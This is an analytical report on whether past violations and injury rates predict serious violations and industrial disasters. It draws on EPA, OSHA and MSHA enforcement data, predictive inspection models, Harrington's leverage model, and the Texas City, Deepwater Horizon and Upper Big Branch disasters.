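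In the largest group, 44 percent of plants, an investment was as costly as a $450,000 fine. An inspection was as costly as a $37,400 fine, and a quarter as a high priority violator was as costly as a $5,600 fine, on top of any actual fines. Given the average fines and inspection rates in the table above, these estimates imply a cost of about $28,000 a quarter for a high priority violator and $9,000 for an ordinary one. At those rates, a high priority violator's costs would equal the cost of an investment after about 4 years, and an ordinary violator's after about 12. This ignores discounting and the risk that an ordinary violator's status will get worse, but it shows why many plants might wait to invest. High priority violators invested in 17.5 percent of quarters and ordinary violators in 4.9 percent.

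A plant may therefore move from ordinary to high priority status without getting worse. It may have kept the same old equipment and put off replacing it until regulators made the delay expensive.

The researchers used the model to simulate what would happen if EPA stopped treating high priority violators more harshly. In the second and third columns below, all violators with the same industry, region and potential for harm pay the same fines, and high priority status adds no burden of its own.

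| | Current system | Equal fines, same total | Equal fines, same pollution | High priority fines doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High priority violators | 1.4% | 30.8% | 2.8% | 1.0% |
| Average fine per plant each quarter | $320 | $320 | $1,980 | $360 |
| Pollution damage per plant each quarter | $1.53m | $4.04m | $1.53m | $1.48m |

If EPA stopped escalating fines but collected the same total, pollution damage would rise by 164 percent. To keep pollution at its current level without escalation, EPA would have to raise fines by 519 percent. Escalating fines more steeply than EPA does now would have a much smaller effect, since doubling the fines for high priority violators would reduce pollution damage by only about 3 percent.

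The direction of these results is more certain than their size. The estimate that 30.8 percent of plants would be high priority violators has a standard error of 14 percentage points. It also depends heavily on the assumption that plants have different costs. In the earlier draft, Blundell and colleagues ran the same simulation with identical plants, and the share of high priority violators rose only to 4.8 percent, while pollution damage rose by about 21 percent. They prefer the version with different costs because it better explains why the same plants invest repeatedly. That is a good reason, but the 164 percent figure then comes largely from plants that the model treats as unusually hard to bring into compliance.

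If the model is roughly right, enforcement makes minor violations look less dangerous in these records, as it can in workplace records. Ordinary violators rarely became high priority ones in 2007–2013, but this might happen more often where repeat violations have no consequences.

### Predicting failed water inspections

Hino, Benami and Brooks (2018) used pollution records to predict which facilities would fail their next inspection under the Clean Water Act, which covers more than 300,000 facilities (Stanford News, 2018). According to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford University, their machine-learning model used each facility's past violations and other characteristics.

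Hino and colleagues estimated that inspectors could find more than seven times as many violations if they went wherever the model predicted the highest risk. No agency could follow that plan exactly, because facilities with low scores would soon realise that inspectors never came, and some states would need far more inspectors than they have. When the researchers gave every facility some chance of an inspection and allowed for differences between states' budgets, they estimated that inspectors would find only twice as many violations.

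Both figures come from simulations. They also measure the performance of the whole model, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from past violations and how much from a facility's other characteristics. Even if most of it came from past violations, the reason could be that the same problems persist. A sewage plant that failed its last inspection because it was too small for its town will probably fail the next one too, without its violations becoming more serious.

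A model that predicted significant noncompliance would come closer to testing escalation. *The Distributive Effects of Risk Prediction in Environmental Compliance* (Benami, Whitaker and colleagues, 2021) reports that EPA has worked with university laboratories on machine learning for a national initiative under the Clean Water Act. But significant noncompliance can last for years, as the 2026 figures show, so a model could do well largely by listing the facilities that already have the label. To test escalation, researchers would have to exclude those facilities and measure how well the model predicted new cases.

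### A field test on hazardous waste

The best evidence that records can predict serious violations comes from hazardous waste inspections. The University of Chicago Energy & Environment Lab (2019) worked with EPA on a model that uses nearly two decades of government data to predict where inspectors will find severe violations. *Can Machine Learning Improve the Environment?* estimates from past inspections that using the model would raise the share of inspections that uncover a severe violation by 46 percent.

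The data behind that estimate covered only about 2 percent of sites, and inspectors don't choose sites at random. If they mostly visited sites that already looked suspicious, a model trained on those visits could be badly wrong about the rest. EPA's staff were unconvinced by the estimate, according to the University of Chicago Energy & Environment Lab, which proposed a direct comparison.

In the field test, which lasted several years, EPA chose half of the sites for inspection and the researchers used the model to choose the other half, according to an announcement in Bay Area Science. The hit rate was 79 percent higher at the model's sites. The laboratory's website gives 82 percent, a negligible difference. The model did better in the field than in the simulation, so unrepresentative data turned out not to be a serious problem here.

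The 79 percent figure is relative to EPA's own choices, so it doesn't show how often the model was right. If the share of sites with severe violations rose from 10 to 18 percent, or from 40 to 72 percent, the increase would be about that size. In the first case, 82 percent of the sites the model chose would still have no severe violation. The test could also overstate the model's performance if inspectors knew which sites the model had chosen and searched them harder.

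The result is still stronger than anything in the OSHA or mine studies, because inspectors visited the sites to check the model's predictions. It shows that old records can help locate severe violations. But the model used many kinds of data, so its success doesn't establish that minor violations helped it predict severe ones. Sites with severe violations in the past may have had them again. The researchers could test whether minor violations mattered by removing them from the data and measuring how far the hit rate fell.

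EPA now uses the model to help choose hazardous-waste inspections across the country, according to the University of Chicago Energy & Environment Lab. The same researchers have since built a model for the Clean Air Act at EPA's request. They estimate that it could almost double the rate at which inspections detect violations, according to *The Robot Made Me Do It*, a project summary from J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials. The researchers have proposed giving inspectors access to the predictions in stages, to see whether the inspectors act on them.

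Better predictions only help if regulators carry out the inspections. EPA and the states fell 20 percent short of their quota for inspecting large producers of hazardous waste in 2020–2024, according to an inspector general's report covered by Borst (2026) in *Watchdog*. About a fifth of these sites had no oversight during the five years, so a lack of recorded violations there is little evidence of compliance.

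## Does a good everyday safety record rule out a disaster?

Some of the worst industrial accidents of recent decades happened at sites whose injury rates were good or improving. One such case is enough to show that a good record doesn't rule out a disaster. People who rely on safety records assume that a site with few injuries is unlikely to have a disaster, but it is harder to tell whether a good record makes one any less likely, because that depends on all the sites that never had a disaster.

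### Personal safety and process safety

Engineers distinguish *personal safety*, which means protecting individual workers from slips, cuts and falls, from *process safety*, which means keeping explosive or toxic material contained. A refinery can improve its personal safety by fitting handrails and making people wear gloves, but these measures don't stop a pipe from bursting. To improve its process safety, it has to replace corroded pipes, test its alarms and relief valves, and train operators to start up the equipment correctly.

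Everyday safety and disaster prevention could still go together, since the same managers are responsible for both. Many safety professionals believe that they do, according to *Linking OII and RMP data* (Elliott, Kleindorfer and colleagues, 2008), but there are reasons for doubt. A company that prevents injuries saves on workers' compensation soon afterwards, whereas the savings from preventing an explosion are uncertain and may take much longer to appear. The paper also quotes Andrew Hopkins, who studied a disastrous explosion at Esso's gas plant in Longford, Australia, which had an otherwise excellent safety record. Hopkins argued that firms attend to what they measure, so a focus on injuries that lead to lost working time can make them complacent about major hazards.

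Managers also get far more feedback from injuries than from disasters. The chemical plants in the study by Elliott and colleagues had 404 employees on average and about 3.4 recorded injuries and illnesses per 100 workers a year. Such a plant has about 14 cases a year, so its managers can tell fairly quickly whether a safety campaign is working. But only about one plant in 20 had a chemical accident with major consequences in five years, or roughly one per plant per century. Even if poor maintenance tripled that risk, a plant would be more likely than not to go 20 years without such an accident.

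### Texas City

On March 23, 2005, explosions at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured 180, according to *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), the final report of the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents. Workers were restarting a unit that processed hydrocarbons when a distillation tower flooded and the pressure inside it rose too high. Liquid escaped into a drum connected to a vent stack that was open to the air. The drum quickly overfilled, and flammable liquid shot out of the stack and exploded. Many of the victims were in or near work trailers close to the stack.

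The Board urged BP to set up an independent inquiry, and BP created and paid for the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker panel after its chairman, former secretary of state James Baker. According to CBS News' *Independent Report Criticizes BP's Safety*, the panel found that BP had significantly reduced personal injuries at its US refineries and had mistaken this for a sign that process safety was acceptable too. The injury figures may have been accurate, but they didn't measure process safety risk.

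OSHA made a similar mistake. It had carried out only one planned process safety inspection at the refinery, in 1998, even though the site had fatal accidents between 1985 and 2005, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP*. A Board investigator said that OSHA concentrated on workplaces with high injury rates. That is a sensible way to find sites where people often get hurt, but it can miss a refinery that has few injuries and enough fuel to kill many people nearby.

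BP had warnings about process safety. Carolyn Merritt, who chaired the Board, said BP had shared audits and studies of the refinery's problems with executives in London and at least one member of its executive board, according to EHS Today's *CSB* (2007). BP made some further investments, but Merritt said they didn't address the core problems. In 2004 BP's executives also challenged the refineries to cut their budgets by another 25 percent for the following year. In a speech reported by Claims Journal (2007), Merritt was less definite about who had seen the warnings, saying that senior managers and the corporate board either did not receive the audits and risk information or failed to respond to them.

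After the explosion, consultants working for the Baker panel found more problems at BP's refineries. Staff had ignored dangerously thin pipes, equipment tests were overdue or badly done, and none of the five refineries had learned properly from its near misses, according to ISHN. These findings are weaker evidence of what managers could have known than the earlier audits are, because the consultants already knew that a refinery had exploded and what kind of problem to look for. But a company can find and count thinning pipes and overdue tests before an accident. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board recommended that BP improve its incident reporting and adopt new indicators of safety performance.

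### Deepwater Horizon

Five years later BP was involved in a second disaster at a site with a good injury record. On April 20, 2010, oil and gas burst out of a well that the Deepwater Horizon rig was drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico. The explosion that followed killed 11 workers and led to the largest marine oil spill in US history. Managers from BP and the rig's owner, Transocean, were on board that day, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury that made anyone miss a day's work.

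Earlier that day, the crew had misread a pressure test meant to show whether the well was sealed. Seven years without a lost-time injury may have been good evidence that people on the rig wore harnesses and lifted things carefully, but it was no evidence that they could interpret the test.

### Upper Big Branch

The Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia, by contrast, had a terrible safety record before an explosion there killed 29 miners on April 5, 2010. MSHA issued 515 citations and orders at the mine in 2009 and another 124 in the first months of 2010. Inspectors ordered miners out of the affected area 48 times in 2009 because of serious violations that the operator, a subsidiary of Massey Energy, knew or should have known about. MSHA said the mine received these orders at nearly 19 times the national rate.

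Many of the citations were for accumulated coal dust and poor ventilation, the mining equivalent of process safety violations. Investigators concluded that a small amount of methane had ignited and set off coal dust that the company had allowed to build up. The case fits the lesson of Texas City better than it first appears to, because at both sites the useful warnings were about the hazard that eventually killed people.

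MSHA screened mines for repeated serious violations and could warn the worst offenders that they faced much tougher enforcement. It warned Upper Big Branch in December 2007, but the mine then reduced its serious violations enough to escape further action. By late 2009 the mine's record was bad enough for another warning, but a computer error left it off the list of mines to warn. Mines could also delay the process by contesting their citations, because the screening counted only final ones.

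Even a correct list might not have saved the miners. A warning would have given the company time to improve its figures, as it had in 2007, but the figures could improve without the mine becoming safe for long. Inspectors already had enough information to know the mine was dangerous. They visited constantly and closed parts of it, but their orders dealt with one violation at a time, and the company kept committing new ones.

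### Similar records and no disaster

To tell whether hundreds of citations are a sign of a coming disaster, we would need to know how many other mines had records like Upper Big Branch's and what happened to them. We know about Upper Big Branch's citations in large part because people died there, as with the pipe maker McWane.

Soon after the Upper Big Branch explosion, MSHA sent inspectors to 57 other coal mines whose safety histories it considered worrying. None of them had a comparable disaster in the next ten years, during which no accident at a US coal mine killed five or more people. If we treat all 57 as similar to Upper Big Branch, one mine in 58 had a disaster.

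That comparison is rough. MSHA chose some of the mines for hazards such as high methane levels as well as for their violations, so not all of them had equally bad records. The extra inspections may also have prevented a disaster at one of them. One in 58 is still much higher than the rate among the roughly 1,500 other coal mines, which had no disasters. But there was only one explosion, and if it had happened at a mine with an average record, citations would look almost useless as a predictor.

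The Baker panel's findings have the same problem. The panel found "material deficiencies" in process safety at all five of BP's US refineries, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board. Each refinery had tolerated serious deviations from safe operating practices, the panel said in a news release quoted by Convenience Store News. Only Texas City had a disaster of this kind. The other four may have been lucky, but five refineries are too few to tell. The panel didn't examine other companies' refineries, so its findings can't show whether BP's deficiencies were unusual. If most refineries had thin pipes and overdue tests, these problems would have been worth fixing everywhere but of little use for predicting which refinery would explode.

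Disasters at sites with good records also can't show whether a good record makes disaster less likely. Many rigs go seven years without a lost-time injury and never have a blowout. If rigs with good injury records have fewer blowouts than others, such a record is still mildly reassuring, even though the Deepwater Horizon had one before its blowout. To settle the question, researchers need data on many sites, including those that had no disaster.

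### Injury rates at 1,086 chemical plants

Such data exist for US chemical accidents. Since 1999, companies that store more than a set quantity of any of 140 toxic or flammable chemicals have had to send the EPA a plan for managing the risk and a history of their chemical accidents over the previous five years. The rule covers oil refineries and chemical plants, but also many poultry processors and cold-storage warehouses, which use large amounts of ammonia for refrigeration.

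Elliott and colleagues matched 1,086 of these plants to the injury and illness figures that OSHA collected from employers. They then compared injury rates at plants that had a chemical accident in 1996–2000 with rates at plants that didn't. The rates below are annual injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers.

| Type of chemical accident | Plants with such an accident | Their injury rate | Injury rate at other plants |
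|---|---|---|---|
| Injured someone | 95 | 3.36 | 3.42 |
| Caused a death, an evacuation, sheltering indoors, environmental damage or at least $100,000 of property damage | 53 | 2.62 | 3.46 |

Plants that had an accident with major consequences had a 24 percent lower injury rate than other plants. This may reflect differences between industries, rather than injury prevention making major accidents more likely. Petrochemical plants, for example, have fewer injuries than poultry plants, where the work involves knives and repetitive movements, but they hold far more dangerous chemicals that could explode.

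To make a fairer comparison, the researchers scored how hazardous each plant's stocks were:

total hazard = sum over all listed chemicals of log₂(largest quantity held ÷ reporting threshold)

For example, a plant that holds four times the threshold quantity of chlorine and eight times the threshold quantity of ammonia scores 2 + 3 = 5. EPA sets lower thresholds for more dangerous chemicals, so the score reflects both how much a plant stores and how harmful those chemicals are.

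After adjusting for this score, Elliott and colleagues found no statistically significant relationship between injury rates and either kind of accident. Their model allowed for a curved relationship, so there is no single figure for how much each extra injury changes the risk. Plants with very high injury rates, above 10 per 100 workers a year, appeared to have more chemical accidents that injured someone, but a pattern this strong could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.14). Separate analyses of 335 food processors and 228 chemical manufacturers gave similar results.

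The researchers concluded that a low injury rate isn't a reliable sign of a low risk of chemical accidents, and that a very high one might be a weak warning. Both conclusions are reasonable, but with only 53 plants in one group and 95 in the other, the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate link. Under-reporting by careless employers could also have hidden a real link, as it may have in construction.

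The study also compared injuries and chemical accidents from the same years, so it didn't test whether one predicted the other. Workers hurt in a chemical accident should be counted in the plant's injury figures, which would tend to make the two look related. Elliott and colleagues still found no clear relationship, although a single accident usually adds too few injuries to change those figures much.

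These accidents were also mostly much smaller than Texas City. Only three of the 1,086 plants had a fatal one. The study is therefore good evidence about leaks that send people to hospital or force a neighbourhood to evacuate, but only indirect evidence about disasters.

### Past chemical accidents as a warning

Smaller chemical accidents might be a better guide to larger ones than injuries are, because they show that a plant has already failed to contain something. *Accident Epidemiology and the U.S. Chemical Industry* (Kleindorfer, Belke and colleagues, 2003) described the first accident histories from more than 15,000 plants. A longer analysis, *Accident Epidemiology and the RMP Rule* (Kleindorfer, Lowe and colleagues, 2007), added a second round of reports from 2004–2005.

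In the first round, 15,145 plants reported 1,896 accidents over about five years. Only 1,173 plants, or 7.7 percent, had any accidents, and 338 had more than one. If the accidents had been spread randomly, about 110 plants would have had more than one, so accidents were clearly concentrated at certain plants.

Plant size and the amount of dangerous material on site probably explain much of this. The chance of an accident in five years was less than 3 percent at plants with fewer than 10 employees and nearly 30 percent at plants with about 1,000. It was less than 4 percent at plants with a hazard score below 5 and about 40 percent at those with scores between 50 and 150.

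Accidents did recur at the same plants over a longer period. Among 10,446 plants that filed both times, Kleindorfer and colleagues report that accident records were correlated between the two five-year periods, because some plants were more accident-prone than others. They mention this only to explain their choice of statistical method, and they don't say how strong the correlation was or test whether it would remain among plants of the same size with the same chemicals. A past accident is therefore probably a warning sign of another, but we can't say how much it adds to what a regulator would already know from the plant's inventory.

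A company's finances may also help predict accidents. In the first round of reports, Kleindorfer and colleagues looked at 2,023 plants owned by 306 companies with public accounts. Each doubling of a parent company's debt relative to its equity was associated with a 12 percent higher risk of injury from chemical accidents the following year, after adjusting for plant size and hazard. Perhaps companies under financial pressure put off maintenance, but heavily indebted companies could also differ in other ways, such as owning older plants.

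The two rounds of reports give another reason not to use injuries to measure disaster risk. Among the plants that filed both times, accidents that injured workers fell by 29 percent, from 761 to 540. Accidents with consequences outside the plant, such as evacuations, fell by only 6 percent, from 325 to 305, which could easily be chance. Some of the improvement may reflect changes in what plants chose to report.

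A single accident can account for much of the harm in such data. The 12,065 plants in the second round reported 1,214 accidents and 44 worker deaths, and 15 of those deaths, about a third, happened in the Texas City accident. A model could have predicted nearly all of the other accidents and still missed Texas City.

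## How do regulators use violation history, and does it find the dangerous sites?

Regulators use past violations partly to guess which sites are dangerous and partly to deter future violations. A firm has more reason to comply now if it knows a violation will bring more inspections and higher fines. Treating past violators harshly can therefore make sites safer even if violation records are a poor guide to which sites are dangerous.

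### Why treat past violators more harshly?

Harrington (1988) gave the best-known version of this argument in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*. He wanted to explain why many firms obey environmental rules even though inspections are rare and fines are often smaller than the cost of complying. In his model, the regulator divides firms into a good group, which it seldom inspects and fines lightly, and a bad group, which it inspects often and fines heavily. A firm moves to the bad group when an inspector catches it breaking the rules, and it can return only after an inspector finds it complying.

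*An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006) tested the model in a laboratory. In one version, inspectors visited the good group in 20 percent of periods and fined violators 50. They visited the bad group in 50 percent of periods and fined violators 300. Complying cost 200 a period in both groups.

A firm in the bad group that thought only about the current period would break the rules, because the expected fine is 150 (half of 300) and complying costs 200. But if it complies, it may get back to the good group, where breaking the rules costs only 10 a period in expected fines. For a firm that complies only while it is in the bad group, the total expected costs from now on are:

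V(good) = p₁F₁ + β[p₁V(bad) + (1 − p₁)V(good)]

V(bad) = c + β[p₂uV(good) + (1 − p₂u)V(bad)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the chances of an inspection in the good and bad groups, F₁ is the fine in the good group and c is the cost of complying. A firm returns to the good group with probability u after an inspector finds it complying, and it weights next period's costs by β. If u and β are both 0.9, the firm's total costs are as follows.

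| What the firm does | Cost starting in the good group | Cost starting in the bad group |
|---|---|---|
| Always complies | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Complies only in the bad group | 599 | 877 |
| Never complies | 1,000 | 1,500 |

Complying only in the bad group is the cheapest choice. But if u falls to 0.1, that choice costs a firm that starts in the bad group about 1,740, and never complying is cheaper. The threat therefore works only if firms have a realistic chance of leaving the bad group.

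The regulator gets more compliance this way without more inspections. The firm in the example spends about 31 percent of its time in the bad group, and the regulator inspects it in about 29 percent of periods. If the regulator instead inspected every firm in 29 percent of periods and always charged the maximum fine of 300, the expected fine would be about 88 and the firm would never comply.

In this example, firms in the bad group comply and firms in good standing break the rules, so violation history predicts the opposite of current behaviour. Anyone who judged the policy by whether it sent inspectors to current violators would think it was failing. In the laboratory, students playing firms complied 63 percent of the time in the bad group and 11 percent in the good group, compared with 100 percent and zero in the model.

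Real firms are more varied. In the model, firms that can comply very cheaply always do, and firms with very high compliance costs never do. Once inspectors catch a high-cost firm, it stays in the bad group permanently. With a mix of firms, the bad group would therefore contain many that will keep breaking the rules, and violation history would regain some of its predictive value. *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted* (Raymond, 1999) shows that Harrington's conclusion doesn't necessarily hold if the regulator doesn't know each firm's compliance costs. *Regulatory dealing* explains the same puzzle differently, suggesting that the agency overlooks some violations in return for better compliance elsewhere.

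Evidence from outside the laboratory is modest. Cason and Gangadharan cite Helland's 1998 study, which found that regulators inspected US pulp and paper firms more often for one or two quarters after a violation, as the model assumes. They also cite Eckert's 2004 study of Canadian petroleum storage sites, which found that inspections deterred later violations only slightly. The simulations of EPA's escalating fines described earlier point to a larger effect, but its size depends heavily on the assumptions.

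A regulator could add a third group for habitual offenders that firms can never leave. In theory, this greatly reduces violations. But if inspectors sometimes cite a firm that has done nothing wrong, every firm eventually ends up in the third group and the regulator has to inspect all of them all the time. A regulator that makes such mistakes therefore needs to let firms leave the group.

### How history changes a fine

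An employer's violation history affects its OSHA fines mainly through the repeat label. In 2026 OSHA can fine an employer up to $16,550 for a serious or other-than-serious violation and up to $165,514 for a repeat or willful one, according to BlueHive's guide for employers, *Q1 2026 OSHA Regulatory Updates* (2026). The maximum for a second violation of the same standard is therefore ten times that for the first. The fine for failing to abate a violation can be $16,550 for every day after the deadline. OSHA did not raise these limits for inflation this year, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Hawaii OSHA Keeps Penalty Levels Unchanged for 2026* (2026), so their real value has fallen slightly.

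Under guidance issued in July 2025, OSHA takes 20 percent off an employer's fine if it has never inspected the employer, or if inspections in the previous five years found no serious, willful or failure-to-abate violations. An employer with only minor violations still qualifies. An employer that passed three inspections gets the same discount as one that was never inspected, although only the first has given OSHA evidence that it is careful. The discount is therefore a poor measure of risk, though it may be a fair way to treat first offenders.

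California has proposed a rule under which a history of minor violations could increase the penalty for a willful one. If the state considered a willful violation "egregious", inspectors would propose a separate penalty for each exposed employee. According to National Law Review's *Cal/OSHA Proposes Rules With Stiff Penalties for Enterprise-wide and Egregious Violations*, a willful violation could qualify if the employer had ten or more *general* or *regulatory* violations, the state's lower classes, in the previous five years. Five serious violations or a history of repeat or willful ones would also be enough. If a willful violation exposed ten workers, treating it as egregious would raise the maximum penalty from $162,851 to about $1.6 million.

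The proposal counts ten minor violations against an employer only after the employer has committed a willful violation. It uses them to judge how much the employer deserves to pay, not to predict a grave violation. The state is taking written comments until November 30, 2026.

### OSHA's list of severe violators

OSHA keeps a public list of its worst offenders under the Severe Violator Enforcement Program, which replaced an earlier scheme in 2010. The current criteria come from OSHA's *Severe Violator Enforcement Program (SVEP)* (2022). An employer goes on the list if a single inspection has any of these results:

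- After a death, or an accident that puts three or more employees in hospital, OSHA finds a willful or repeat violation, or a failure to abate, that is serious and directly related to the accident.
- In any other inspection, OSHA finds at least two willful or repeat violations or failures to abate, all involving serious hazards of high gravity.
- OSHA treats the case as egregious, for example by issuing a separate citation for each instance of a violation.

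Minor violations almost never put an employer on the list, however many there are. The only real exception is egregious recordkeeping violations. Even serious violations don't count unless they are also willful, repeated or never fixed. OSHA's staff also aren't allowed to add up the results of several inspections, so an employer's history matters mostly because a violation counts as repeated only if there was an earlier one.

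According to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Federal investigators cite Florida roofing contractor for willfully, repeatedly ignoring fall protection standards* (2026), OSHA had inspected Orchids Builders, a Florida roofing company, seven times since 2023 and found fall-protection violations each time. After visits to two building sites in January and March 2026, OSHA cited the company for two willful and four repeat violations and proposed $349,754 in fines. Under the ordinary criterion, two high-gravity violations from one of those visits would put the company on the list, but one from each visit would not, even though its workers would be in about the same danger either way.

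Once an employer is listed, OSHA must normally inspect it again within two years of the citation becoming final, even if the employer has proved that it fixed the violations. Inspectors check for similar hazards as well as the original ones. OSHA can also inspect the company's other sites, negotiate a company-wide settlement or ask a federal court to enforce its orders. Employers can get off the list, as Harrington's model requires. OSHA removes an employer after three years if it has fixed the hazards, paid its fines, had a follow-up inspection and received no further serious citations for related hazards. Since 2022, an employer can leave after two years if it sets up a safety management system that an independent expert verifies.

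About 500 employers were in OSHA's Severe Violator Enforcement Program in 2022. That September, OSHA dropped a rule that violations outside fatal accidents had to involve particular hazards, such as falls, to qualify an employer for the program. Doug Parker, then head of OSHA, said the old criteria had been "unnecessarily artificial" and had missed employers with repeated willful violations, according to Construction Dive, a trade publication. He expected the change to add 80 to 100 employers a year. OSHA wanted states to adopt equivalent rules within about six months, but some took longer. Virginia's safety agency, VOSH, used a 2013 directive until it issued *Program Directive 02-024B* (2026).

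Construction Dive also analysed OSHA's construction data and concluded that the program had not caught all of the worst contractors, in either commercial or residential building. Its figures for the 30 largest general contractors cover 2012–2021, so they reflect the older, narrower criteria. Construction is the industry where serious violations probably do predict later deaths, so the program may be missing some of the sites where violation records are most useful.

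But it is hard to identify the worst builders. Construction Dive ranked the large contractors by violations per inspection, to avoid penalising those that OSHA visited more often. Tutor Perini had the highest figure, at 1.5. About two thirds of inspections of these contractors ended without a citation, and many citations were reduced on appeal. A lawyer for Whiting-Turner said he had cut its 80 initial violations to 50 and its fines from $186,119 to $39,705. A successful challenge may mean that the citation was wrong, or only that the company had a good lawyer. To find out whether the list identifies dangerous employers, researchers would have to compare later deaths at listed firms with those at similar firms that narrowly missed the criteria.

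### Mines with a pattern of violations

MSHA has had a stronger power since 1977. If it finds that a mine has a *pattern of violations*, inspectors who find another significant and substantial violation there order miners out of the affected area until the operator fixes the violation. These orders are a much bigger threat than a fine to a mine that loses money whenever production stops. The mine can get off this status if an inspection of the whole mine finds no significant and substantial violations.

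MSHA first used the power in April 2011, a year after the explosion at Upper Big Branch, by notifying two coal mines. In 2013 it changed the rule to remove two of the weaknesses that had helped Upper Big Branch avoid action. MSHA no longer has to warn a mine and give it a chance to improve its figures before acting, and it can now count citations that the operator is still contesting.

Under the screening criteria published at that time, a mine qualified for review if, over 12 months, it met all of these conditions:

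- It had at least 50 significant and substantial violations.
- It had at least 8 of them per 100 hours of inspection, or at least a quarter of them involved high negligence or reckless disregard.
- It received at least 0.5 of the tougher kinds of citation or order per 100 hours of inspection.
- Its injuries were more severe than average for its type of mine.

A mine with at least 100 significant and substantial violations and 40 of the tougher citations or orders also qualified, whatever its injuries.

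These criteria avoid some of the problems with raw counts because they adjust for inspection time and, for most mines, require bad injuries as well as violations. But they don't count minor violations, and a mine needs many inspections to accumulate 50 of the more serious ones, so a small mine could be very dangerous without qualifying.

Very few mines qualify. Plant Services reported that MSHA found none in one screening. The threat of closure may have persuaded the worst operators to improve, in which case an empty list would be a sign of success. Operators may also have learned to keep their figures just below the thresholds. The number of mines on the list doesn't show which explanation is right, but injury trends at mines just below the thresholds might.

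### Choosing sites by their injuries

OSHA has relied more on injury rates than on violations to plan inspections of workplaces other than building sites. Until 1999 it targeted industries with many injuries, but inspectors found that many of the workplaces they visited were fairly safe, according to *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety* (Li and Singleton, 2017). OSHA then introduced *Site-Specific Targeting*, which ranked individual workplaces.

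According to Weil, the Supreme Court ruled in the late 1970s that OSHA must choose its programmed inspections by documented, neutral criteria. In construction, OSHA responded by picking sites at random from lists of active projects. Many of its offices excluded small projects, so inspectors spent much of their time on big contractors with better records. In 1993, inspectors found violations in 51 percent of inspections of large national contractors and almost 69 percent of other construction inspections.

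Site-Specific Targeting satisfied the court's requirement with a formula. Each year from 1996 to 2011, OSHA surveyed 60,000 to 80,000 workplaces in hazardous industries, nearly all with at least 40 employees. It put the roughly 3,500 with the highest injury rates on a primary list and the next 7,000 or so on a secondary list. In 2008, a workplace made the primary list if it had reported at least 11 injuries per 100 workers that led to days off, restricted work or a job transfer, or at least 9 per 100 that led to days off.

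The scheme now accounts for about 1 percent of federal OSHA inspections. It produced 652 inspections between April 2023 and December 2024, or about 370 a year, according to National Law Review's *OSHA Issues Updated Guidance Site Specific Targeting Inspection Program*. Inspectors found more violations on these visits than on other programmed visits outside construction, which suggests that injury rates help to locate violations. OSHA renewed the scheme in 2025, using injury figures for 2023.

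### A random test of inspections

OSHA's local offices often couldn't inspect every site on their lists, so the agency's software picked some at random. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) uses this natural experiment to compare later injuries at the sites the software picked with those at other sites on the same office's list. Because the selection was random, differences between the two groups should reflect the inspections.

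The study covers the 2001–2010 lists. Its sample contains 16,141 listings, each representing one workplace on one year's list. The software assigned 6,977 of them to inspection. By the end of the following year, inspectors had visited 73 percent of the assigned sites and 6 percent of the others. They later reached more of the unassigned sites because many appeared on another year's list.

Each inspection prevented an average of 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a 9 percent reduction. An injury counts as serious if it leads to at least a day off work, so most were much less grave than the word suggests. Comparing all sites assigned to inspection with all unassigned sites shows a smaller reduction of about 3.5 percent, because some assigned sites were not inspected and some unassigned ones were. This estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range from almost nothing to about 7 percent.

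Li and Singleton studied the same scheme by comparing workplaces just above the cut-off for the primary list with those just below. They estimate that an inspection reduced the rate of injuries causing days off, restrictions or transfers by about 20 percent in the following year, but found no effect after that. The improvement was clearest in manufacturing. Their method measures the effect only for sites near the cut-off, which may explain part of the difference between the two studies' results. Both studies suggest that inspections prevent some injuries, but neither measured deaths.

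The scheme also gives a partial test of whether the threat of an inspection is enough to reduce injuries. Workplaces just above a cut-off were about 30 percentage points more likely to be inspected within two years than those just below. Johnson and colleagues looked at sites near the cut-off that inspectors never reached and found no difference in injuries. This is only weak evidence against Harrington's model, because firms in the model know which group they are in. OSHA didn't tell workplaces that they were on the list until an inspector arrived, and the cut-offs changed from year to year. Workplaces couldn't respond to a threat they didn't know about, so we can learn little from this result about the effect of a public list like the one for severe violators.

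### Predicting injuries without citations

Johnson and colleagues then asked how many injuries OSHA could have prevented by doing the same number of inspections at different sites on its lists. They used machine learning to predict how many serious injuries each site would have without an inspection and how many an inspection would prevent.

To check the predictions, the researchers trained the model on uninspected sites in a randomly chosen half of the sample and applied it to uninspected sites in the other half. They repeated this with 250 random splits. The predictions typically explained 68 percent of the variation in the number of serious injuries (an R² of 0.68), and 70 percent on listed sites outside the randomised sample.

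The model used a site's past injuries, number of employees, hours worked, industry, location and age, along with a credit score. It also included whether the site had ever had an OSHA inspection, whether one had followed a recent complaint, and the average fines in its industry. But it didn't include the number or type of violations inspectors had found at the site itself.

OSHA can therefore predict injuries fairly well without knowing a site's citation record. Johnson and colleagues didn't test citations, so adding them might have raised the 68 percent or left it unchanged. A large improvement seems unlikely, because past injuries were much more useful than violations in the mine forecasts by Morantz and colleagues. Anyone with the data could check by rerunning the model with each site's past violations added, split into minor and serious ones.

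The 68 percent figure also overstates how good the predictions are. The model predicts the number of injuries rather than the rate, and a warehouse with 1,000 workers will nearly always have more injuries than one with 50. Much of the model's predictive power probably comes from site size. It would explain less of the difference between two warehouses of the same size, which is the comparison a regulator needs to judge how well each is run.

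### What injury rates miss

Ranking sites by reported injuries has the weakness discussed earlier, that honest employers report more injuries. Finkel (2013), a former director of health standards at OSHA, argued in *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* that the agency's approach sends inspectors to many firms that comply fully with the rules, while missing firms that under-report injuries and firms whose hazards haven't hurt anyone yet. The last group is large because workers exposed to a toxic dust may not fall ill for decades.

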